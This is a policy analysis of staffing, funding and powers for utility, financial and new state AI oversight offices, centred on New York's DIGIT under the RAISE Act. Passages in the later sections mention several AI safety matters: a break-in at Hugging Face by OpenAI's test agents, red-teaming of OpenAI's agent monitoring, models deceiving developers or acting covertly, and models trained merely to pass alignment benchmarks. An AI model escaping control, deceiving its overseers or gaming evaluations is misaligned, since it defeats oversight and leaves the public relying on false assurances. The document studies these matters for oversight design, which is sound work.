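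Some of the added capacity has gone to new duties, including a state loan and grant program for power plants. The plan reports no change in the speed or quality of the commission's decisions. The next Sunset review, scheduled for 2028–29 according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Public Utility Commission of Texas* page, should be a better test.

New York's utility regulator had 462 full-time employees in January 2023, down from more than 700 at its peak in the 1990s. Kinniburgh reports that the regulator's head of audits said it lacked the resources to check utilities' data in detail. This mattered to customers who had fallen into debt during the pandemic. The state approved another round of aid for them in May 2023, but the money took nearly a year to arrive, a delay that staff blamed on the utilities' accounting errors.

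Slow rate cases can hurt customers too. One case involving two upstate utilities ended six months after the new prices were due, and the companies then made up the missed revenue through steeper initial increases.

The agency said it had enough staff for its core mission, but John Howard, a former chair of the commission, thought it was clearly short in certain positions. He said new employees gain a few years' experience and are then worth more in the market than in government. The utilities they regulate are among the employers competing for them.

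In 2024 New York raised the agency's operating budget by $30 million, including nearly 20% more for personnel. The agency had hired 43 people that year by August, but dozens of posts were still empty. The legislature also put it in charge of permits for renewable energy and new transmission lines. The chair of the state senate's energy committee admitted that legislators do not usually ask whether an agency has enough staff when they write a bill.

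Vacancies can also hide a shortage of specialists. In its *FY 18 Annual Report* (2018), the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission asked for enough money to cut its vacancy rate to 5% and recruit accountants, lawyers, economists and engineers. The new posts it requested were for pipeline safety, fire and arson investigation, and rail, so it would have to hire the specialists it wanted for its cases into vacant posts. The legislature could therefore authorize technical posts without funding them.

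New Mexico later reduced the number of commissioners from five to three. The commission's *New Employee Orientation* now lists technical advisers, an economist and a research analyst among the commissioners' support staff. The list doesn't show how many of those posts are filled.

### Higher pay or more posts

An agency losing staff can raise salaries or hire more people at the old salary. Suppose a new analyst needs two years to become fully useful, and the agency replaces everyone who leaves at once. If a share *q* of the staff leaves each year, then over time

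share of staff with at least two years' experience = (1 − q)²

The table applies this to an imaginary office with ten analysts and $300,000 more to spend.

| | Analysts | Salary | Leave each year | Salary bill | Analysts with two years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | $120,000 | 20% | $1.2 million | 6.4 |
| More posts | 12.5 | $120,000 | 20% | $1.5 million | 8.0 |
| Higher pay | 10 | $150,000 | 8% | $1.5 million | 8.5 |

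Raising pay works slightly better than adding posts, and it leaves the experienced analysts with 1.5 beginners to train instead of 4.5. But the result depends on how many people stay because of the raise. If the raise reduced departures only to 15%, the office would have 7.2 experienced analysts and would do better to add posts.

Some people leave for reasons other than salary. The Texas commission also cites a lack of chances for promotion, which is a particular problem in a small office, where an analyst may have to wait for her boss to retire. A senior technical grade without management duties would help.

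### Who pays the regulator

A regulator funded by *general taxes* is financially independent of the firms it oversees, but it competes with schools and hospitals for money and may lose staff in a recession. Revenue from *fees* for services, such as processing a licence, rises and falls with the number of applications. Fees suit a medical board with thousands of licensees better than an AI office that issues no licences.

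A *levy* on the industry is usually steadier, although the legislature may let the agency spend only part of the money and use the rest elsewhere. A law can make this harder by requiring that the money go into a separate account and that any surplus reduce the next year's levy.

In New York, for example, a 2022 law let the Department of Financial Services charge virtual currency companies for their supervision, as it already did with banks and insurers. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Law Gives NYDFS Authority to Make Virtual Currency Business Activities* (2022), the companies do not pay for work that benefits only firms regulated under the banking or insurance laws. Dodd Frank Update reported that they receive four bills a year based on estimates and a fifth that adjusts for actual expenses. The department can therefore recover its costs even if its estimates are wrong.

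A levy does not guarantee that an agency can hire. Savings and loans paid fees for their supervision, but at the end of 1983 the federal budget office still ordered staff cuts that discouraged recruitment in Dallas. New York's pandemic hiring freeze covered every state agency. A law that creates a levy should also exempt the posts funded by the levy from general hiring freezes.

Paying for a regulator can also give companies influence over it. The savings and loans even owned the regional banks that employed their supervisors. When only a few firms share the cost, each has a strong interest in keeping the agency small, because each saves money whenever the legislature cuts the budget. The agency also depends on each firm staying in the state. Suppose five developers fund a $10 million office and the largest pays half. If that developer stops doing business in the state, the other four must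 pay twice as much or the office must shrink. Setting fees by a formula in law gives firms fewer chances to bargain than negotiating them every year, and a reserve would keep the office running if one left.

### New York's virtual currency unit

The same department used its levy to help build a technical team. Since 2015, companies have needed a licence called a BitLicense to do virtual currency business in New York. The unit that oversees these companies grew from three people to more than 60 under Adrienne Harris, who became superintendent in 2021, according to Axios' *New York financial regulator Adrienne Harris on crypto authority* (2023).

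Other accounts of its growth differ. Harris's successor, Kaitlin Asrow, had run the division that oversaw these companies, and Schwartz (2025) reported in *Top crypto regulator Adrienne Harris steps down* that her staff had grown by 60 in four years. But Asrow (2026) told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that the virtual currency team had tripled. She joined in 2022, so she may have started counting after the first new employees arrived.

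To build support for this department-wide hiring, Harris took legislators, companies and consumer advocates an analysis of what could go wrong in the financial industry if the department lacked staff. She described the analysis in testimony to the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget* (2024). The department hired 336 people in two years. It also began tracking every filing more than 60 days old, and in 2023 it cleared over 11,000 of them in banking and insurance.

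The virtual currency unit has issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million through enforcement, by Asrow's count. In 2023 the department ordered the company Paxos to stop issuing a dollar-linked coin for the exchange Binance. The larger staff could evidently complete difficult cases. But penalties, like medical boards' disciplinary rates, are weaker evidence of whether customers are safer.

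The best independent evidence is a January 2024 audit by the state comptroller, which found only "limited assurance" that the department was overseeing licensees adequately, according to Accounting Today's *NY comptroller criticizes regulator's crypto oversight prowess*. According to CoinGeek's *BitLicense oversight criticized in New York comptroller report*, examinations due every two years took place three years apart on average. Two of the eight applicants in the auditors' sample had not finished the fingerprint checks, and some licensees had not sent in required financial reports.

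The department replied that the problems predated Harris and that it had dealt with them. The auditors said several remained, according to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024). The audit began in April 2022, while the unit was still growing, so its findings are better evidence that a handful of people could not do the job than that 60 people cannot.

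The new unit is large for its task, with about two employees for each of its 32 licensees in January 2024. It had also stopped approving every new coin itself and let companies certify their own listings if their process was sound. Even with that many staff, the department lacks an independent test of its results, and a second audit would be a cheap way to get one.

### Specialists, analysts and lawyers

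The savings and loan case is the best clue to which staff matter most, because the Home Loan Banks separated two jobs. Examiners checked a firm's books for technical compliance, but only supervisors could judge what its loans were worth and ask for corrections. Fewer examiners than supervisors left Little Rock, yet the firms still took far more risk once the supervisors had gone. Examinations also fell, so the loss of judgment does not explain all of the added risk. But Kandrac and Schlusche note that Agarwal and colleagues found no link between the number of bank examiners and how lenient they were.

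A small office therefore needs at least one or two senior specialists who can recognize a bad answer and have the standing to challenge it. Hiring more than that may be a poor use of money. The two experienced supervisors who did move to Dallas were each responsible for almost 250 institutions, a workload that skill could not offset.

Much of the work left undone in Texas and New York, such as checking utilities' data and tracking cases, was suited to mid-level analysts. An analyst who read last year's filing can see what the company has quietly changed. A small office should probably fill most of its posts with analysts like this and pay them enough to stay past their second or third year.

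Lawyers matter most to an agency that is always in hearings, like the Texas utility commission. An AI office with few proceedings could manage with one lawyer who knows its statute well and borrow others when a developer refuses to hand over documents. It should arrange this help in advance. The 250 people who came to Dallas did their job in six weeks, but arrived more than two years after the supervisors left.

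## The new AI oversight offices: duties set against staff

New York is building its AI office almost from nothing, much as it built its virtual currency unit. California has given similar work to an existing agency, and Illinois will rely partly on private auditors. The three states' AI safety laws share nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

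The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only very large training runs cross. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's RAISE Act defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

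### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). Developers must send incident reports within 15 days to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Its total headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many of its staff can judge an AI report.

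SB 53 does not require independent audits. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to speed up a separate system for auditing the safety of AI models, as Fox-Sowell reported in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

Illinois's law, SB 315, does require audits, but only from 2028. It also has the strongest rules on whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, give the employee monthly updates and summarize the disclosures for officers and directors every quarter. The channel costs the state almost nothing, but the summaries go to the company's own leaders, who may already know about the problem. Employees who want to tell the state can call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline,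 where someone has to recognize that a call about a model's behavior is serious.

Auditors who are not state employees will do much of the checking, but Illinois will still need people who can tell a good audit from a poor one.

### New York's office and its money

New York's office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Governor Kathy Hochul asked for $21.2 million for it, and the legislature approved $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026). The approved amount is about 2% of the operating budget of the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office.

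Only part of the $10.4 million is for frontier AI. Asrow, the department's head, described DIGIT to legislators as a central body for digital safety and technological governance, which covers much more than the RAISE Act. The legislature also rejected Hochul's plan to regulate data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. If DIGIT was going to run that program, the cut reduced its work as well as its money, but the Senate's report does not connect the two decisions.

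DIGIT's $10.4 million would still pay for about 60 people at $170,000 each. That is the average for the ten cannabis enforcement posts the legislature added in the same budget, at a total of $1.7 million. AI engineers cost more than cannabis inspectors, and DIGIT will also need computing and outside experts, but in its first months the office has probably lacked staff more than money.

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches the subject at Fordham's law school. His background suits an office whose first tasks are to register companies and write rules. DIGIT will need someone else to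 judge whether a developer's test of its model's ability to help with biological weapons was sound.

*As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a survey of state AI officers in which 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges and 56% said their states had no dedicated AI budget. These officers mostly manage how state agencies use AI, so the figures do not describe offices like DIGIT, but they suggest that DIGIT will compete for staff with other governments as well as with the developers.

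It is less clear how much of the office's cost developers will pay. In January 2026, before the law's final text appeared, the law firm Alston & Bird listed assessing fees among the department's new tasks. Government Technology reported that the office would "assess" large frontier developers, which could mean evaluating them or charging them.

### What each duty asks of the office

An office can do five things with a developer's document, each harder than the last. Suppose a developer writes that its newest internal model poses little risk. DIGIT can *receive* the document and store it safely. It can *read* the document and notice that it leaves out cyberattacks. It can *question* the developer about the omission, *verify* the answer against the company's own test logs, or *test* the model itself.

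For each of the RAISE Act's main duties, the table's middle column gives the least that DIGIT can do, and the last column gives what it would need to do to avoid relying on the developer's word.

| Duty | Least the office can do | To check the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, renewed every two years | Receive | Verify the owners against other records |
| Published safety framework, updated yearly | Read | Verify that the company follows it |
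| Published report with each new model | Read | Test the model |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months | Receive, read and keep confidential | Question the developer and verify against test logs |
| Incident report within 72 hours | Receive and read | Question the developer and verify against system logs |
| DIGIT's own yearly report, from January 2028 | Read the year's incidents together | Verify against reports from customers and other states |

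The work listed in the middle column is light. Five large developers that each released four models a year would produce 5 frameworks, 20 model reports and 20 quarterly summaries, and one good analyst could read all 45 documents. Registration adds little work, since it covers a company's names, addresses and owners with stakes of at least 5%. DIGIT opened registration in November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

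The last column is much harder, and the law gives DIGIT little help with it. None of the powers that Wiley lists would let the office inspect a developer's records or run its models, as an insurance examiner can go through claim files. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessment, but it can choose the evaluators. It may also redact its published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It has to justify the redactions and keep records of them, and an investigator could start with those records.

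In practice, New York pays DIGIT to receive and read filings. The attorney general, who enforces the law and can subpoena records in an investigation, will have to do most of the verification. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for this work called ASSET (AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency), under Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit will also handle online scams, privacy, chatbots that fail to respond to suicidal users, and AI-made intimate images. The RAISE Act could easily become its lowest priority, because those other cases have victims who complain and a misleading safety framework may not.

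Splitting the work between two offices creates another problem. DIGIT's staff will see the confidential summaries and may notice that something is wrong, but ASSET has to prove it. DIGIT can choose which reports to share, and an analyst's vague concern about a document could easily go unreported, so the two offices should agree in advance on what DIGIT passes on.

DIGIT's best tool is probably its power to write rules, including further reporting requirements. For example, it could require an evidence index with each quarterly summary. Hochul has also said the state could look into an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a system down. The power to require more reports may not extend to requiring a kill switch. If it does, engineers will have to check that the switch works.

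### Incidents the law may miss

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it decides that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition prevents a developer from delaying the deadline by putting off its own decision, as hospitals have done for decades. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable public safety agency within 24 hours.

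The definition of an incident is weaker. It has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

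A break-in like the one at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents may be among the most useful warnings a state could get, but such a break-in normally injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage. It would therefore be reportable only if it qualified as deception, and the developer would be the first to judge whether that deception showed a materially higher risk. An honest company might well conclude that it had nothing to report. The break-in might appear in the quarterly summaries of internal risks, but up to three months later.

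DIGIT may learn little even when a developer reports an incident. Three days after a break-in, a company often doesn't know how it happened. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. DIGIT's rules can explicitly cover information from after an incident, so an obvious early use of them would be to require a second report after, say, 60 days.

Legislators will learn about incidents mainly from DIGIT's yearly report, in which the office must combine the details and remove names. There are so few developers that, if only one serious incident occurred in a year, almost any description detailed enough to be useful to legislators would identify the company.

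### What a $1 million fine deters

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. The table shows the chance of detection needed at each cap for the expected penalty to at least equal the gain from a violation, the same test used for insurers.

| Gain from the violation | Needed with a $1 million fine | Needed with a $3 million fine |
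|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 7% |
| $1 million | 100% | 33% |
| $10 million | impossible | impossible |

A gain of $10 million is plausible. The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in about $9.6 million a week. If reporting an incident would delay a new model by several weeks, the company could gain more by not reporting it than it would lose to the fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

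The attorney general could seek a larger total penalty by proving several violations. One $1 million fine and four $3 million fines add up to $13 million, which would deter the $10 million violation if the chance of detection were at least 77%. Few regulators catch close to that share of hidden misconduct. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity will probably deter companies more than the fines will.

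After a hearing, DIGIT can itself fine a developer $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to register or to correct false information. That comes to only $365,000 a year, but it should be enough, because DIGIT can easily find out which companies ought to have registered, and few of them would gain much by hiding an address.

A developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own safety framework. This is useful when the framework contains a specific promise, such as running a named test before each release. But the developer writes the framework, and the easiest way to avoid a violation is to promise less, so the fines could make frameworks vaguer. An analyst who compares each year's version with the last should still notice when the developer drops a promise.

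### National offices that test models

Some governments already employ people to do the work in the last column of the duties table. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly eight times DIGIT's. It has tested many leading models before release, but it cannot compel a developer to hand one over.

The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists, but its job is broader than overseeing frontier models. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, which includes the office, demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million. That would deter a violation worth $10 million to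 the company if the chance of detection were just over 3%.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, about what New York has given DIGIT. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for the center.

New York will have neither testers like Britain's nor a right of access like Europe's. The right of access would be cheaper to add, because the state could change the law and then hire contractors to use it. Without that right, a larger staff would mostly read the same documents more carefully.

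### Disclosure or verification

Two think tanks published long reports on these laws in the autumn of 2026. In the Carnegie Endowment's report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The choices they say California still faces include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

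*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, emphasizes disclosure. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Neither report recommends that the state start by telling developers how to build a model, and the Carnegie group also calls SB 53 a first step.

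If oversight relies mainly on publication, a small office can concentrate on making sure that companies publish on time, because researchers, journalists, customers and rivals can find many of the faults in a safety framework. If the state has to verify what companies write, it needs technical staff or contractors with access to records.

Publication will probably expose some broken promises, because outsiders can use a released model and compare it with the developer's report. But only the state, among outsiders, will see the quarterly summaries about internal models, and the public cannot use those models. The case for verification is therefore strongest for the risks from internal models.

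### Who should make the rules

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI separately. An official told Spangler that a patchwork of conflicting laws would hurt American innovation and the country's chances in the global AI race, and that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and put some states' federal broadband money at risk.

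An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one (*preemption*) and a court can strike one down. KPMG (2026) warned that some state AI laws might face such challenges. New York's law lets DIGIT accept compliance with a federal rule in place of some of the state's own reporting requirements, but KPMG thought it unclear whether this would reduce the risk.

The states answer that they are filling a gap and have deliberately aligned their laws. Hochul said New York's law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark", according to CIO Dive. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard that starts in the states, which it calls "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules.

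The states have the better argument on the core duties, because a developer can write one framework and publish it for everyone. The details differ. California allows 15 days to report an incident, New York allows 72 hours, and only Illinois requires an audit. A company can avoid conflicts by following the strictest rule on each point, at a cost that is small for a firm with $500 million in revenue. But then the strictest state in effect sets the national rule, which is what the White House objects to. The states' best reply is that Congress could replace their laws with a federal one whenever it agrees on what that law should say.

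The Great American AI Act would be one such replacement. Fox-Sowell reported that a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June 2026 to reject it because it would preempt state AI laws. It was still a discussion draft in November. The proposal has some merit, because a federal center with $100 million could test models in a way that DIGIT cannot. But if the center still depended on developers' consent, the country would be giving up the states' power to require reports in return for testers.

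The dispute may already be making it harder to hire. An engineer who leaves a developer for DIGIT would probably take a large pay cut, and a court or Congress could end the office's main duty before she had learned how to carry it out. New York could reduce that risk by guaranteeing its first technical staff several years' work elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services, which also needs people who can examine the AI that banks and insurers use.

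## How many people a credible AI oversight office would need

How many people DIGIT should hire depends on what New York wants it to do with the documents developers send. The illustrative calculation here starts with assumed hours for each task, then replaces them where the work of other regulators or evaluators provides better estimates.

### A first estimate

A full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year after holidays, sick leave and training. Managers, lawyers and rule writers add roughly 40% to the staff who do the reviewing. So

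FTEs = (hours for all tasks ÷ 1,600) × 1.4

Suppose the office oversees ten developers and inspects each one once a year, with four people spending eight weeks there.

| Task | Number per developer | Hours each | Hours for ten developers | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk summaries | 4 | 40 | 1,600 | 1.4 |
| Safety framework | 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 2.6 |
| Model reports | 3 | 120 | 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Incidents | 5 | 80 | 4,000 | 3.5 |
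| **All reading** | | | **12,200** | **10.7** |
| Examination | 1 | 1,280 | 12,800 | 11.2 |
| **Reading and examinations** | | | **25,000** | **21.9** |

An office that only reads needs about 11 people, and yearly examinations double that to about 22.

### Checking the assumptions

The examination takes the most hours, and it can be compared with one recent exercise. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week inspection by two people, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They read OpenAI's code and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen engineers and researchers, and wrote a 61-page report.

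At 40 hours a week, that is 240 hours for one safety system at one company. A 1,280-hour examination could cover about five such systems. State examiners would probably be slower, because the two visitors were specialists and OpenAI was cooperating. Still, 1,280 hours looks reasonable and is not far above the roughly 900 hours state financial examiners can give each insurer.

Eighty hours per incident is probably too few for an office that investigates. California's medical investigators close about ten serious cases a year per post, which works out to up to 160 hours per case. At 160 hours per incident, the examining office would need 25 people instead of 22. An office that can only read the developer's own account has less to do, so 80 hours may be enough.

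The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the office of 25.

| Change | Staff |
|---|---|
| Five developers instead of ten | 13 |
| An examination every two years | 20 |
| One incident per developer each year instead of five | 20 |
| One risk summary a year gets a 240-hour review | 27 |
| Six model reports per developer instead of three | 29 |
| Six examiners work full time at each developer | 98 |

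Permanent teams inside the companies would add by far the most to an office's headcount. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to Akinai (2026), in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun. A state that wanted six full-time examiners at each of ten developers would need almost a hundred people.

The office's staffing needs also depend on how many developers the law covers, because each one adds work to every other task. Legislators control that number through the law's revenue and computing thresholds. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend choosing thresholds that fit the policy's goals and changing them as the technology changes. A legislature that lowers a threshold to cover more developers should raise the office's budget in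 the same bill.

Five incidents per developer per year is probably too many under New York's narrow definition of an incident, but many incidents can still occur at once. The examining office would have the equivalent of about five full-time staff for incidents. If one security flaw affected all ten developers at once, investigating it would take those five people eight full weeks. The office would have to pull examiners off other work, so it should decide beforehand which examinations can wait.

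### What expert reviewers could and could not tell

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give a better idea of what skilled readers can do with a filing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 65 pages on *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the company's threat modeling is sufficient. A lawyer could check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but judging the claims takes someone who knows how companies train and test models.

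Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

The three reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So a careful reader can agree with a company's conclusion but reject most of its argument. A regulator should record its judgments of both the conclusion and the argument, because a conclusion that depends on limited abilities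 may be out of date by the next model.

The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring. The internal version still did not settle the main question, because the reviewers doubted that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk.

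New York's law gives DIGIT a summary of each internal risk assessment, and a summary may well leave out examples like these. DIGIT could try to use its rulemaking power to get one full assessment a year from each developer. If three people spent two weeks on each assessment, each review would take 240 hours in total, and the office would need about two more people.

Questions and outside evidence can add to a review, as METR's other reviews show. For a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. DIGIT could ask similar questions, but Anthropic was free to refuse METR, so the state should make answers to DIGIT compulsory.

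In its review of another Anthropic report, on whether the same model could automate research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and badly framed to support much of a conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field supported that conclusion. If it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. An analyst with the survey data could have found the miscount, but a reading office would have needed someone else's tests to know that the conclusion was probably right anyway.

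Reviewers with more access can still disagree with the developer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it.

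A state office with a legal right to the evidence could see it without the company's permission, but it would still need someone able to decide what to do when two groups of experts interpret the same data differently.

### Three levels of office

The table compares an office that reads filings, one that also examines developers, and one that also tests models. It assumes $400,000 a year for each technical specialist, including benefits, and $170,000 for everyone else, which is the cost of a cannabis enforcement post in the New York State Senate's budget report. For the testing office, it also assumes that each of 30 new models a year takes 480 hours to test and that eight people work full time on building and updating the tests.

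| | Reads filings | Examines developers | Tests models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11 | 25 | 49 |
| Technical specialists among them | 2 | 12 | 29 |
| Pay | $2.3 million | $7.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Computing and outside help | $0.3 million | $2 million | $15 million |
| **Yearly cost** | **$2.6 million** | **$9.0 million** | **$30.0 million** |

The *reading office* needs analysts who compare documents closely, a lawyer, and two specialists who can recognize a bad answer. For computing, it needs only a secure document system and some AI tools. It can credibly announce that a developer published its framework on time, dropped a promise from last year's version, or failed to answer a question, but not that the developer follows the framework.

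Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. An office that only reads company reports would have learned of the gap when Anthropic disclosed it in the August risk report, months after it ended. An examiner could have asked for a list of every way people reach the models, then checked the logs for each to see whether the filters were running.

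The *examining office* needs specialists who can do that check, including security engineers, people who have trained large models, and investigators who know how to interview an engineer. They would do most of their work on the developer's computers, so the $2 million would go mainly to contractors and travel. This office can claim that the company's records matched particular statements in its filings on a certain date. It has to name the statements it checked, because readers will otherwise assume it checked them all.

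The *testing office* also needs specialists in biological weapons and cyberattacks, and engineers who can run large numbers of AI agents safely. It can report its own results for a particular model under particular conditions, but those results do not prove that the model is safe. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, points out that a company's training may only have taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

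METR's experience supports assessing whole companies regularly over testing each model at release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents the companies used internally during one month. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called such periodic assessments much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessments of a single model at its public release. Periodic assessments suit a state office because it can plan examinations in advance but cannot predict when a company will finish a model.

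Ten developers that just met New York's $500 million threshold would together take in $5 billion a year. The reading office would cost 0.05% of that, close to the share of premiums that pays for insurance departments. The examining office would cost 0.18% and the testing office 0.6%. Fortune reported that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, about 70 minutes of its revenue would pay for the examining office for a year.

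DIGIT's $10.4 million would also cover the examining office if DIGIT had no other duties, but New York has not given DIGIT the legal power to carry out examinations.

### Competing with developers' pay

Many of the specialists in the table could earn more at a developer, but the examining office needs only twelve of them. Paying each an extra $200,000 would raise the office's yearly cost by $2.4 million, to about 0.23% of the revenue of the ten smallest possible developers. Civil service pay scales are a bigger obstacle than the money. A legislature could exempt these posts from the scales or let the office hire specialists on fixed contracts.

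The shortage of people is harder to get around. If METR needs six staff for one developer, ten teams of that size would take 60 people with rare skills, whom the states, the federal government and the companies would all be competing to hire. That is a good reason to start with examinations that last a few weeks, so the same specialists can visit several developers. Some people will accept lower pay for the access and the chance to influence how companies behave, but an office should not plan on finding 60 of them.

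### Using AI to review AI companies

AI tools can help with the reading by listing every promise in a framework, comparing two versions of it, and searching thousands of log entries for gaps. Cotra mentions that METR did not publish its prompts, which suggests that it used AI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

If such tools halved the time needed to read frameworks, model reports and risk summaries, the reading office could manage with about 7 people instead of 11. The examining office would save the same number of hours but still need about 22 people, down from 25, because examiners and investigators do most of its work. It could cut staff much further only if the tools also sped up interviews and record checks.

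AI systems also make mistakes that are hard to notice. When Perez and Kloese gave AI systems a fake insurance filing, the systems missed more than half of its known faults. Newer systems will do better, but an office can measure how much better only by planting faults of its own. A staff member could add ten false statements to an old filing every few months and count how many the tool finds.

The best AI tools come from the companies that the office regulates. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the company's misalignment assessment by its own model, Claude. A regulator can read that review but should not rely on a developer's model to assess that developer. It could put the same questions to a competitor's model and investigate where the answers differ. For confidential filings, running a model with downloadable weights on the state's own computers would be safer, even if that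 model is a few months behind the best.

### When a thin office misleads the public

People may assume that the state has checked a model when an analyst has only read its report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this objection to the plan to place METR staff inside Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges, who writes under a pseudonym, argues that METR has too few people, is not independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

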